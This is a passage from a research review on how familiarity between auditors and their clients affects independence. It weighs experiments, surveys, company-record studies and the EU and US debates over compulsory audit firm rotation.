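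However, the test was too small to settle the question. It had 56 agents, with nine or ten in each combination of side and closeness. Agents who never met their principals were biased by $1.4 million on average, and the rest by $3.5 million. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true difference could be anywhere from about $0.5 million in the opposite direction to nearly $5 million in the expected one. Chatting about hobbies is also a poor substitute for years of shared work. Although an experiment this short can show that bias starts quickly, it can't show whether ten years would increase it.

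The result may also not carry over to reviewers because the agents had acted as advocates and committed themselves publicly before they judged. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have matched their private figure to their public one just to be consistent. Their position resembles that of a safety researcher who helps a team argue for releasing its model, but not that of one who only tests the model.

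The participants had answered newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, and most were in their twenties. They had only a short report to go on, so a principal's asking price may have influenced them more than it would an expert. They risked $3 or $6. They faced no punishment for fraud, which Moore and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious difference from professional life. Expertise and fear of a lawsuit might reduce the bias.

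### A second loyalty

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that it was "psychologically impossible" for auditors to stay objective while they worked so closely with clients. King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, thought they had overlooked auditors' ties to one another. An auditor belongs to a team, a firm and a profession, and ties to any of these might counteract the client's influence. King tested this idea on 44 pairs of students and published the study in *The Accounting Review* in 2002.

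In each round, a "manager" held money belonging to an investor and chose whether to steal 48%, 70% or 88% of it. At the same time, an "auditor" chose how much theft to expect. An auditor who expected more theft ran a more expensive audit that was more likely to catch it. If the audit missed the theft, the auditor might have to pay damages, which rose with the amount stolen. An auditor who expected the least theft earned 22.3 points on average if the manager stole the least, but lost 3.7 if the manager stole the most. An auditor who expected the most theft earned 17.9 points in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

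King then varied whether managers could send a message before each round promising to steal the least. Sessions with messages opened with five "get acquainted" rounds in which the manager's choices affected nobody's pay, so a manager could build a reputation for honesty without losing money. King also varied whether the auditors formed a group. In the group sessions, they introduced themselves to one another, wore name tags, chose a team name and worked on a quiz together. King also told them that the member with the highest damages would have his or her name posted on the board.

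| Setting | Rounds in which the auditor expected the least theft | Rounds in which the manager stole the most |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, no auditor team | 42% | 46% |
| Messages and opening rounds | 68% | 62% |
| Auditor team | 31% | 34% |
| Messages, opening rounds and auditor team | 48% | 51% |

Non-binding promises made auditors much more trusting, and managers took advantage of it. Belonging to a team cancelled most of the extra trust. This supports the prediction from social identity theory that a strong tie to the profession protects an auditor, and is a counterexample to the "impossible" claim. The percentages come from about 200 rounds per setting, played by only 11 pairs. King reports the same pattern, with weaker statistical significance, when each person is counted only once.

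The team's effect is harder to explain. Its members had a name and a quiz in common, but they also faced public embarrassment if they trusted the wrong person. Fear of that embarrassment could explain the whole effect without any sense of belonging. If so, accountability to colleagues is what matters in practice, and a friendly team of auditors that never looked at its members' mistakes might not help at all.

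King calls the extra trust a self-serving bias, but the game has little to do with sympathy, since the auditors gained nothing by protecting a dishonest manager and lost money when they believed one. Their behaviour fits the second half of the IESBA definition, an accountant who is "too accepting" of a client's work. Their mistake was also easier to correct than an agent's slanted valuation. After 18 or 19 rounds, King showed each auditor what the manager had actually chosen, and the pairs played six more. Among auditors who had received messages without belonging to a team, the share of trusting choices fell from 68% to 47%. Real auditors may wait years to learn whether a client deserved their trust.

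## Experiments, surveys and interviews with working auditors

Working auditors have training, licences and reputations that King's students lacked, and any of these might keep a friendly client from swaying their judgment. Researchers have tested this mainly by sending auditors questionnaires and invented cases. The auditors report how they feel and what they think they would do, but no real accounts depend on their answers.

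### Asking auditors how attached they are

Client identification is the degree to which auditors define themselves as belonging with the client. Researchers usually measure it by adapting a questionnaire that Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published in 1992 to study graduates' attachment to their old college. People rate how far they agree with statements such as that criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult, or that they say "we" when they talk about it. The scale measures closeness more directly than tenure does.

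Bamber and Iyer (2007) surveyed 252 practising auditors in the United States for *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*. They found that auditors identified with their clients, and that those who identified more were more likely to give way to the client's position in a dispute. Experienced auditors and those who identified strongly with their profession were less likely to give way.

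Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, asked similar questions of Swedish auditors outside the four largest firms. Their Swedish-language summary, *Påverkar en identifiering med klienterna revisorers oberoende?* (Öhman and Svanberg, 2015), reports 141 complete replies to 600 questionnaires. The respondents had worked for their largest client for ten years on average. They still tended to identify more with their profession, at 3.31 on a five-point scale, than with the client, at 2.73.

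Auditors who identified more with the client were still more likely to accept its accounting. They also admitted more often to cutting corners, such as skimming documents, although corner-cutting was rare overall. The second result concerns detection, because an auditor who skims a contract may miss a problem in it.

Svanberg and Öhman also found that auditors did not identify more with their more important clients, which suggests that identification is not just economic bonding. Auditors did identify more with clients they had served for longer. They may have grown attached to these clients over time, or they may have handed the clients they disliked to colleagues.

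Two years later, Öhman and Svanberg (2017), in *Äventyras revisorers oberoende av karismatiska klienter?*, reported a second survey, with 200 replies from 1,000 auditors. This one included a case in which the auditor had formed a clear view on a material item and the client strongly disagreed. On a ten-point scale, where ten meant they would certainly hold their position, the auditors averaged eight. Those who identified more with their largest client were more willing to give way, as were those who found its leader charismatic. Because the auditor in the case had already reached the right judgment, giving way would soften only what was reported.

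A charismatic client leader can influence an auditor at their first meeting, before they have had time to become close. Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2017), in *The relationship between transformational client leadership and auditor objectivity*, used answers from 198 auditors to test whether an inspiring leader weakens objectivity by making the auditor identify with the company. Identification explained only part of the link between inspiring leadership and weaker objectivity. However, the auditors rated how inspiring the leader was, and an auditor who already feels comfortable with a client may rate its chief executive more highly.

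Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2018), in *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, asked 152 experienced Swedish partners how they would open a negotiation over an adjustment to their largest client's accounts. Partners who identified more with the client were more likely to say they would start by conceding or compromising.

In all these surveys, the same person reports both the attachment and the likely decision, usually in one sitting. This is a weakness because an easy-going auditor may feel close to clients and also dislike arguments, without either causing the other. Most of the Swedish auditors never replied, and those who did may have overstated how firm they would be. Even so, the link runs in the same direction in all the surveys, which cover large and small firms in two countries. It is therefore fairly likely that auditors who feel they belong with a client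 are more lenient towards it, but we cannot tell from these surveys how much of the leniency the feeling causes.

### Commitment and trust

In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting* (2015), Herda and Lavelle distinguished between identifying with a client and being committed to it. Committed auditors feel responsible for serving the client well but still see it as separate from themselves. They found that identification was associated with lower objectivity and commitment with higher objectivity.

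For example, a committed auditor might work through the weekend so that a family firm can meet its bank's deadline, then tell the owner that the stock is worth less than he thinks, seeing the bad news as part of the service. Such frankness may be easier in the private companies that Herda and Lavelle studied, where the owner often runs the business and has good reason to want accurate figures. Managers of a listed company may want figures that please the shareholders, so commitment to those managers could have a different effect.

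In this group of studies, the most direct challenge to the familiarity threat is *Trust and Professional Skepticism in the Relationship between Auditors and Clients* (Aschauer, Fink and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 233 real pairs of auditors and client executives in Germany. The auditors rated how far they trusted the executive's goodwill and integrity, and the executives rated how sceptical the auditor was. Executives rated the more trusting auditors as more sceptical, the opposite of what we would expect if trust replaced scepticism. The result held after controlling for factors such as the age of both people, the size of both firms and the length of the relationship.

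Aschauer and colleagues asked both auditors and executives, which avoided the problem of one person supplying both answers. But their scale for scepticism covers a questioning mind, a search for knowledge, autonomy, self-esteem and an understanding of other people. These are all flattering traits, so an executive who gets on well with an auditor might score her highly on them whether or not she has ever made him change a number. An auditor may also trust an executive because he is honest, and that trust does no harm. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that rules to keep auditors and clients apart will not increase scepticism. Their data do not establish this, because they did not compare auditors under different rules or count the errors that anyone found. Their result does show that clients do not necessarily see auditors who trust them as pushovers.

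Earlier research on trust is just as divided. Aschauer and colleagues cite two studies in which trust reduced scepticism, one in which trust increased it, and a 2009 study by Kerler and Killough that did not find the expected harm.

### Closeness on the first day

Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, ran two experiments in which the auditors had no history with the client. Auditors who identified more strongly with the client because they shared its values agreed more with its preferred accounting. The effect disappeared when Bauer made the auditors think about their professional identity.

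Bauer argues that auditors can form a strong attachment to a client early, and that replacing them every few years will not prevent it. His experiments show that early attachment can happen, but not how often it does in practice. They are consistent with the Swedish finding that identification rises with tenure, since an attachment can form early and still grow.

If Bauer is right, studies that compare long and short tenures may understate the effect of closeness, because some of the new auditors they treat as unattached may already feel close to the client. A finding of no difference could mean that both groups were equally lenient.

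### Friendly clients, pushy clients and rude ones

Pressure from a client may affect an auditor differently if the auditor likes the client. Koch and Salterio (2017), in *The Effects of Auditor Affinity for Client and Perceived Client Pressure*, tested this with 144 German auditors, all with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions. According to *Auditor's Dilemma*, an article from the Smith School of Business at Salterio's own university, the auditors read a case with problems in the accounts, such as plain errors and difficult judgments. In one version, the client's managers asked the auditor to consider the adjustments in light of merger talks. In the other, they said that the auditor should waive any further changes, and that keeping the audit depended on the success of the talks.

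Auditors with a greater affinity for the client proposed smaller corrections, and the explicit threat also reduced them. But auditors who felt the pressure was excessive proposed larger corrections than those who felt less of it. Koch and Salterio explain this with the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people favour the conclusion they want only while they can still see themselves as reasonable. When a client pushes too hard, the auditor finds it difficult to keep believing that she is being objective. They found a similar reaction when they reanalysed a 2003 experiment with American auditors.

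The evidence for this backlash is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the threat. Koch and Salterio decided which auditors received the threat, but the auditors themselves reported how intense it felt. An auditor who had already decided to resist might describe the pressure as excessive. If the backlash is real, though, a friendly request could be harder to resist than a crude one, because the auditor gets no warning that her independence is at stake. "I've never met an auditor who wants to be bribed," Salterio said, making a similar point about motives.

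Messier, Robertson and Simon (2015), in *The effects of client management concessions and ingratiation attempts on auditors' trust*, found that when a manager conceded the first disputed item, auditors trusted the manager more and proposed smaller corrections in total. Flattery and similar behaviour added only a little to this trust, and only after a concession. However, auditors were no more likely to propose totals that let the company meet analysts' profit forecasts, possibly because they were more alert to a number that managers obviously want to reach.

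Bad relations with a client can also weaken an auditor's judgment. Researchers at the DeGroote School of Business in Canada found that dealing with a rude client made auditors scrutinise the client's decisions less effectively, apparently because the encounter upset them. A study comparing warm relationships with hostile ones could therefore find no difference in audit quality, even if both had reduced it.

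### When the finance chief is a former colleague

Auditors often leave their firms to run the finances of other companies, including ones their old firms audit. American law bars a firm from auditing a company whose top finance executive worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. Michael Favere-Marchesi and Craig Emby of Simon Fraser University tested whether such a gap is long enough, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Are CFOs and Auditors Too Cozy?* (2018) describes their experiment in detail.

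Favere-Marchesi and Emby recruited 140 audit managers from the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in Canada and the United States. The managers had to judge a biotechnology company's goodwill, the amount a buyer paid for another business above the fair value of its net assets. If the purchased business disappoints, the company has to write the goodwill down, which reduces its profit. The finance chief wanted no write-down. The researchers made the evidence unfavourable enough to raise doubts but not to settle the matter.

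| What the managers read about the finance chief | Managers | Agreed with no write-down |
|---|---|---|
| Until two years ago, a partner at their own firm who had worked with them on this client | 46 | 76% |
| A former partner at another Big Four firm | 48 | 48% |
| Nothing about earlier jobs | 46 | 39% |

In the last two groups combined, 44% of managers agreed. Comparing the first two groups is fairer, because in both the finance chief had been a Big Four partner. Their results differ by 28 percentage points, but the groups are so small that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 47 points.

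Loyalty could explain the result, but so could credibility. The former colleague had worked on this company's audit, so he knew both the business and the firm's methods, and a sensible manager might give his opinion extra weight. Among managers who agreed with the finance chief, the first two groups were about equally confident and both were more confident than the third, which suggests that credibility played some part. Favere-Marchesi and Emby accept that the result could reflect reduced scepticism and that credibility also had an influence. The evidence on goodwill was mixed, so nobody can say that the managers who agreed were wrong.

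They also conclude that a gap of one or two years is too short. The experiment supports this only in part, because the former colleague had always left two years earlier. To learn whether the effect fades, they would have had to tell some managers that the finance chief had left ten years earlier. The managers had also never met him and were reacting to a few lines of text. Real shared history could strengthen the effect, or it could weaken it if managers remembered the colleague's mistakes.

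In a real audit, a partner reviews the manager's decision before the firm signs anything. Almost none of the experiments include this step, which could correct much individual bias. But reviewers also hear what their colleagues think of a client. According to research that the American Accounting Association publicised in 2015, auditors with strong feelings about a client's staff commonly discuss them with the rest of the team. A reviewer who has heard for weeks how helpful the finance director is may not judge the file impartially.

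### How former auditors steer an audit

In *When the client is a former auditor*, Daoust and Malsch studied how clients behave, whereas most research on familiarity focuses on how auditors think. They interviewed 36 former auditors who had become controllers, chief accountants or financial analysts and now dealt with the junior auditors visiting their companies. The interviewees shared training, methods and professional circles with their reviewers, a bond that can be called technical kinship.

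Their influence often begins before the auditors arrive. Because they know which documents an auditor will ask for, they prepare complete, numbered files, and one said that the auditors "just have to verify them and flip the pages". This saves time and fees, but it also affects what the auditors look at, since a junior who is given a tidy file is less likely to ask for something that isn't in it. Another interviewee sent the auditors his treatment of each new kind of transaction before the end of the quarter. If the auditors objected, he changed it, and the disagreement never appeared in their records.

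Some of the interviewees taught junior auditors during the audit, explaining what a test was for when the juniors asked. A few had trained the same juniors at their old firm and kept coaching them, including on where they didn't need to look. Daoust and Malsch point out that an auditor in this position depends on the client for her understanding of the job as well as for information.

Former auditors could also refuse requests with authority. One told a junior that he didn't need a document and should have his manager call, and the manager called and apologised. Another, who had moved to a client of his old firm, already knew the firm's position on the disputed questions and how his former boss thought, which he compared to a card game in which everybody shows their hand.

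Auditors detect fewer problems this way because they see only a selected part of the evidence and learn from the client how to interpret it. This can happen even if they like no one at the client and report everything they find. A partner's review offers little protection, since evidence the junior didn't collect isn't in the file the partner reads.

The interviews also contain evidence against a softening effect. Many of the former auditors sympathised with the visiting team and wanted to make its work easier, and one worried about his reputation at his old firm. Such a person may be more candid with auditors than an ordinary accountant. Some resisted when auditors tried to hand them part of the audit work. Most of the interviewees also thought themselves superior to the juniors, so they may have exaggerated their influence. Because Daoust and Malsch did not check any files for missed errors,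 their interviews are good evidence of how technical kinship can weaken a review, but not of how often it does.

### Loyalty to the profession

Bamber and Iyer's survey supports the prediction that auditors who identify strongly with their profession are less likely to give in to a client. Öhman and Svanberg found no such link in either Swedish survey. Firm size doesn't easily explain the disagreement, because more than half of the auditors in the second Swedish survey worked for the Big Four. Öhman and Svanberg suggest that auditors can identify with their profession and their client at the same time, and that nobody yet knows what effect this has.

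The experiments are more encouraging, possibly because surveys measure how strong an auditor's professional identity is in general, while Bauer varied whether auditors were thinking about that identity when they made the decision. A person can care deeply about being an auditor and still not have it in mind when a pleasant controller is explaining a forecast.

In *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors*, Burt (2014) asked 83 internal auditors, who are employees of the organisation they check, to rate the seriousness of four weaknesses in a company's internal controls (the procedures that prevent errors and fraud). Some imagined that the weaknesses were in their own company, and others in a subsidiary it had just bought. As a reminder of their professional standards, about half first read a summary of their institute's code of ethics and confirmed that they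 followed it. The rest read an unrelated news article. The table shows how far each group's ratings were from the average, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Where the weaknesses were | After the news article | After the code of ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Own company | 0.27 less serious | 0.33 more serious |
| Newly bought subsidiary | 0.03 more serious | 0.08 less serious |

A comparison group of 34 external auditors was almost exactly at the average. So internal auditors were somewhat lenient towards their own company without the code, and stricter than the external auditors with it.

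The leniency is the less certain part of this result. The difference from the external auditors was only marginally significant, and internal auditors felt barely more attached to their own company than to the subsidiary. Burt's tests also appear to count each person's four ratings as separate observations, which would make the results look more certain than they are. He cites two earlier studies with conflicting results. Internal auditors were, if anything, stricter than external ones in an experiment, but more lenient in a study of company records.

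The effect of the code is larger, but stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Reading a code of ethics just before a test also gives participants a strong hint about what the researcher hopes to see. Burt measured the effect of a single reminder within one sitting, but an auditor who signs the same declaration before every job may stop noticing it.

Professional identity seems to help most when an auditor has ambiguous evidence and is inclined to read it as the client does. It can do little for an auditor who never received the important document. It may also explain why some auditors in Koch and Salterio's study pushed back when a client's demands threatened their view of themselves as independent.

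Internal auditors may have an advantage in getting employees to disclose problems. In another of Burt's experiments, 85 employees imagined that an auditor was interviewing them about weaknesses in their company's controls. They were more willing to tell an internal auditor than an external one, and the difference came from the serious weaknesses. External auditors can narrow the gap somewhat by serving clients well. A research summary from the American Accounting Association reports that clients give such auditors fuller and less biased evidence. But a company that replaced its internal auditors with outsiders to avoid leniency might hear less about its worst problems.

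## Company records: how long an audit firm has served a client

Company records cover thousands of real audits, so researchers don't have to rely on surveys and invented cases, which show how auditors expect to behave. American databases record which firm audited each listed company each year, so researchers can count how long a firm has served a client and compare that with signs of audit quality.

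A firm's tenure is a crude measure of closeness, because the people on the audit change while the firm stays. According to Accounting Today's *Big Four increase audit fees as tenure grows* (2018), the first 21 companies in the Dow Jones index to publish their annual reports that year had kept the same auditor for 66 years on average. Hardly anyone working on those audits can have been there at the start, but the firm's income from the client, its files and its usual way of doing the audit do last that long. Studies of firm tenure are therefore better at detecting economic bonding and habit than friendship.

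### Why long relationships look better

Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), in *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings*, used accruals to test whether long relationships harm reporting, at a time when reformers were calling for compulsory rotation. They found that companies that had kept their auditor for longer had less extreme accruals, the opposite of what they would have found if long relationships harmed reporting.

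Most later studies also found more problems when the audit relationship was short. Singer and Zhang list studies that link short relationships to more restatements, more fraud and fewer going-concern warnings just before a bankruptcy. They found far fewer studies with the opposite result. In one, by Chu, Church and Zhang, companies with long-serving auditors set aside less money for bad debts.

The measures are weak, however. *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (Bell, Causholli and Knechel, 2015) quotes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, as finding no direct link between the size of a company's abnormal accruals and the chance that the board's inspectors would detect a failed audit. Restatements are ambiguous too, because fewer of them under a long-serving auditor could mean either that clients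 made fewer errors or that more errors stayed hidden.

Staff figures in the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) show that 29% of companies that announced a serious restatement between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditor within the previous year, while only 11% of all companies changed auditor in an average year. About 3% of companies restated each year, so the rate was roughly 8% among those with a new auditor and 2.4% among the rest. The higher rate may not mean that new auditors do worse work, because a restatement corrects old accounts, many of which the previous firm had approved. The new firm may have found its predecessor's mistakes, or the company may have dismissed the old firm during an argument about them, which would be reverse causation.

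Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, tested how much of the usual finding comes from comparing different companies. An invented example shows how such comparisons can mislead. One company keeps its auditor for three years and has discretionary accruals of 6% of its assets each year. Another keeps its auditor for fifteen years and has accruals of 2% throughout. If a researcher pools the two, average accruals are 4% in the first three years of a relationship and 2% after that. This makes it look as if long service improved the audits, although neither company's accruals changed.

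Zhou and colleagues found that long relationships between clients and audit firms differed from short ones from the start, in ways that also affect measures of audit quality. When they compared each pair's later years only with its own earlier ones, the link between tenure and quality disappeared. This is strong evidence against the claim that long service improves audits, at least by the usual measures. It counts equally against the claim that long service harms them, although the benefits of learning about a client and the harm from softer judgment could be cancelling each other out.

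### How long errors last

Singer and Zhang tried to avoid reverse causation by measuring how long errors lasted in company accounts. They collected 3,465 misstatements at American companies between 2000 and 2013. For each one, they counted the audit firm's tenure only up to the year the misstatement began, so that the error could not affect the tenure figure. They measured how long the error lasted by the number of annual reports in a row that contained it. An error that appeared only in quarterly reports scored zero, since the audited annual accounts were right.

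Before adjustment, misstatements lasted an average of 0.92 years under auditors who had served for three years or less, and 1.49 years under auditors who had served for at least eleven. But the long-serving auditors had larger and older clients, and errors at large companies take longer to find. After Singer and Zhang adjusted for size, age, profitability, complexity and several other differences, misstatements were 9.4% shorter under short-tenure auditors and 6.4% longer under long-tenure auditors than under auditors who had served four to ten years.

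Those percentages are hard to convert into months because the statistical model adds one to every duration before taking logarithms. By a rough calculation, adjusting for measured differences between companies cut the gap between the short- and long-tenure groups by about two-fifths, from nearly seven months to about four. Four months of wrong accounts can cost investors money, but unmeasured differences could explain more of the gap. Singer and Zhang accept that they ruled out only reverse causation. They still compared different companies with each other, so Zhou and colleagues' criticism of earlier work applies to theirs too.

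Their choice of cases may also have exaggerated the result. They left out 2,318 misstatements during which the company changed auditor, so that each error belonged to one firm. A long misstatement leaves more time for such a change. If new relationships also end more often than old ones, this rule would have removed many long misstatements from the short-tenure group and made new auditors look quicker than they are.

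The sample is also limited to errors that someone eventually found. If long-serving auditors stop most simple errors before they reach the accounts, the errors that remain would be the well-hidden ones, which take longer to discover even under a good auditor. Slow discovery would then be compatible with better audits overall.

Singer and Zhang found that misstatements lasted about 2% longer with each extra year of tenure during the first ten years, with no further trend after that. If learning dominated, audits should have improved fastest in those early years. Misstatements were also larger under longer-serving auditors, by about 17% in year ten compared with year one. The link between tenure and duration was roughly half as strong after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American audit rules.

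### What happened to Arthur Andersen's clients

When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors regardless of the quality of their accounts. Singer and Zhang used this as a natural experiment. They found 87 former Andersen clients whose misstatements began in 2000 or 2001 and ended only after the new auditor arrived. They compared these with 868 clients of the other large audit firms whose misstatements began in the same quarter and who kept their auditors throughout.

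Misstatements at the former Andersen clients lasted 2.98 years on average, against 3.43 years at the others, a difference of about five and a half months. Some Andersen clients had followed their old audit team to its new employer, so they should have benefited less from a fresh look. Singer and Zhang didn't observe which clients had done so, but estimated the likelihood from features such as the company's accruals and complexity. The difference was smaller among clients more likely to have followed their team.

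The new auditors may have been suspicious of anything Andersen had approved. To test this, Singer and Zhang looked for a larger effect among clients of the Andersen offices behind well-known scandals, such as the Houston office that audited Enron. They found no significant difference. But only about 16% of the 87 companies, around fourteen, had used those offices, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The extra attention that Andersen's former clients drew from journalists and short sellers may also have exposed errors sooner.

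A new auditor also has less to lose by reporting an old error, because the previous auditor missed it. This advantage of changing auditors would exist even if Andersen's staff had never liked their clients. The test also shows what happens when a relationship ends, whatever its length, and does not compare long relationships with short ones.

Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, studied 407 former Andersen clients and got a less encouraging result for rotation. They assumed that a client had kept its old audit team if it moved to the firm that had taken over its local Andersen office. Companies with more aggressive accruals were more likely to make that move, perhaps because their managers preferred an auditor who had already approved their estimates. How long Andersen had audited a company made no difference to the choice.

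Blouin and colleagues found that among companies with high discretionary accruals, those that had left their old audit team still had high accruals in their first year with the new auditor, while accruals fell at those that had stayed with the team. If familiarity had been keeping accruals high, they should have fallen at the companies that left.

The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because Blouin and colleagues measured accruals in a single year, while Singer and Zhang measured how long known errors lasted. The Andersen teams that moved may have become stricter because new superiors at their new firms reviewed their work and they knew that the public distrusted them. Blouin and colleagues also had to leave out clients of the New York, Chicago and Houston offices, because they could not tell where those teams had gone. Bell and colleagues count another study of former Andersen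 clients, by Cahan and Zhang, among the few that link longer tenure with worse audits. The Andersen evidence makes it fairly likely that a new auditor finds some inherited errors sooner, but it gives no clear sign that accounts improve more generally.

### One firm's reviews of its own work

Bell and colleagues studied the results of a Big Four firm's internal quality reviews of 265 American audits. One of them had worked for the firm and obtained the results. The firm's reviewers had read the audit files and judged whether the auditors had gathered enough suitable evidence and followed professional standards. These judgments measure the auditors' work more directly than accruals or restatements do. However, an auditor can document an audit well and still miss a fraud, and the reviewers were judging colleagues.

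First-year audits were rated lowest in quality, even though auditors spent more hours on them than on later ones. At public companies, quality rose slowly and was not significantly better than in the first year until the relationship had lasted more than 13 years, according to a summary from the University of Kentucky. It was highest in the longest relationships. At private companies, quality improved quickly after the first year but later declined, and in very long relationships it was no better than in a first-year audit.

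The results for private companies are what one would expect if auditors learn fast and soften slowly. Bell and colleagues suggest that regulators and investors kept the auditors of public companies careful even before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Consistent with this explanation, higher fees for consulting and other extra services went with better audits at public companies and worse ones at private companies. If they are right, long service does the most harm where few outsiders check the reviewer's work.

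Relying heavily on this comparison would be risky. The 265 audits came from one firm and covered both types of client and every length of relationship, so few can have involved private companies the firm had audited for a very long time. Auditors of a private company may also document less because they expect fewer people to read the file. The results for public companies do not fit easily with those of Singer and Zhang, who found errors lasting longer during the same early years in which Bell and colleagues found little change.

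### Does the money make auditors lenient?

Economic bonding requires an old client to be worth more to the auditor than a new one. In the fee study that Accounting Today covered, Aloke Ghosh and Subprasiri Siriviriyakul found that Big Four fees rise over time much as the theory of low-balling predicts. On average, the fee was 13% higher in the second year than in the first, 22% higher in the third, 28% higher by the twelfth and 32% higher by the fourteenth. Bell and colleagues also found that first-year audits had discounted fees, even though they took more hours.

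Rising fees probably mean rising profits, since Gipper, Hail and Leuz found that audit hours fell while fees rose during a partner's term. Two-thirds of the fee increase comes within the first two years, so an audit firm has a strong financial reason to keep a client even early in the relationship.

An audit firm can have a reason to be lenient without being lenient. Kitto (2025), in *Profit Persistence in the U.S. Audit Market*, used confidential data on what Big Four firms earned for their time. Some audits stayed unusually profitable year after year, which should not happen in a fully competitive market. Auditors spent fewer hours where profits persisted, but audit quality was better. The better quality is the opposite of what the simplest account of bonding predicts, though profitable clients may just be well-run companies that are easy to audit.

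Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, estimated a model of the whole audit market. In the model, companies decide whether to misstate their accounts and whether to keep their auditor, audit firms decide how good an audit to provide, and both consider future years. The estimates imply that an audit costs less to produce as the auditor gets to know the client, so the audit firm provides a better audit for a lower fee and the client is less likely to misstate its accounts.

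Cheynel and Zhou also used the model to predict what compulsory rotation would do in the United States. In the model, an audit firm that must eventually leave gains less from keeping a client, so it invests less in quality. Companies change auditors more often, even before the limit, so more of them have a new firm that does not know them. Misstatements become more common, and the Big Four's market share falls.

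In this account, the prospect of keeping a client makes auditors work harder, whereas DeAngelo's theory of low-balling implies that it makes them easier to threaten. Both effects could exist. The model can estimate their relative strength only if it describes the market correctly, and its prediction about rotation concerns a policy that American companies have never faced. Its finding that fees fall with tenure also conflicts with Ghosh and Siriviriyakul, who report that fees rise.

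Personal ties can help an audit too, depending on whom they connect. Companies sometimes appoint a retired partner of their audit firm to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit. *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee* reports that these companies were less likely to dismiss the partner's old firm. They also had better audits, lower fees and shorter fieldwork. In the experiment by Favere-Marchesi and Emby, auditors were more willing to accept a finance chief's accounts when he was a former colleague. A finance chief wants the auditor to accept the numbers, while a committee member is supposed to make sure someone challenges them. But careful companies may be more likely to appoint former auditors to the committee, which could explain their better audits.

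### Why Europe required rotation and the United States did not

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) makes listed companies, banks and insurers change their audit firm after ten years. A country may allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit, as FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014) explains. The regulation sets a maximum "to address the familiarity threat", according to its preamble, which European audit regulators quote in the CEAOB's *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019).

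The European Commission wanted to reduce excessive familiarity, stop auditors carrying errors forward from year to year, and encourage fresh thinking. It considered a change of partner insufficient because "the main focus of the audit firm remains client retention", so a new partner would be under the same pressure to please the client. According to *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, European policymakers also hoped to reduce the dominance of the largest audit firms in the market.

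Italy has required rotation since 1975, so its records can help test whether auditors go easy on clients to keep their fees. In the years studied, a firm could serve three terms of three years each. Singer and Zhang describe a study by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta in which auditors became more conservative in their last term, when they had no renewal to lose. This fits the economic bonding explanation, although auditors may also be more careful when a successor will soon read their files. Another Italian study found worse accruals in the first three years after a change, so rotation may have led to weaker audits in the first term as well as stricter ones in the last.

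The newer European evidence is just as divided. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined 6,103 annual reports from 29 countries between 2018 and 2022. New audit firms substantially changed the list of issues that auditors said had needed most attention, while new partners changed it little. This shows that new firms look at different things, but not that they find more errors. According to EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?*, Mnif and Bouassida (2026) found that discretionary accruals fell after the European reform. The reform also restricted consulting by auditors and strengthened audit committees, so rotation may have contributed little to the fall, and in the same data longer tenure was associated with better audits. *Change or not to change?* (2026), a conference paper on the hundred largest London-listed companies from 2015 to 2019,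 reports no significant link between tenure and accruals, even beyond ten years.

In the United States, Congress considered firm rotation while writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but left it out and asked GAO to study it. GAO estimated in 2003 that rotation would raise the cost of a first-year audit by at least 17% of the fee. The PCAOB revived the idea in 2011. Its chairman, James Doty, argued that any serious discussion of auditors' independence had to address "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor", as the law firm Cooley recalls in *PCAOB Nixes Mandatory Auditor Rotation*.

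The magazine CFO counted more than 684 letters in response, about a quarter of them from chief financial officers. One of these officers, Daniel Cancelmi of Tenet Healthcare, told the PCAOB that changing the lead partner every five years, as American law already required, achieved as much as changing the firm would. Investors also seem to have disliked the proposal. Singer and Zhang cite a study in which share prices reacted badly to events that made rotation more likely. The House of Representatives passed a bill against it in 2013, and the PCAOB dropped the plan in 2014.

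Research did not determine policy on compulsory audit firm rotation in Europe or the United States. In a 2014 review, Lennox concluded there was too little evidence to say whether rotation helps or harms. European lawmakers, acting after the financial crisis, were willing to accept known costs to guard against an uncertain danger, while American lawmakers wanted proof of a benefit before imposing those costs.

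The PCAOB later settled for disclosure, requiring auditors to state in their reports the year they began serving the company, starting with financial years ending after mid-December 2017. *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) compares companies that had to comply at once with others that did not yet have to, and finds some evidence that audits improved. It finds no strong sign that they improved more among long-serving auditors, who should have had the most to correct if long service had been making them lenient.

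## Company records: audit partners and compulsory rotation

How long a partner has served a client is a more direct test of the familiarity threat than how long the firm has, because a partner can grow close to a client in a way that a firm cannot. Fewer studies use partner tenure, because few countries published partners' names until recently.

### Before partners had to leave

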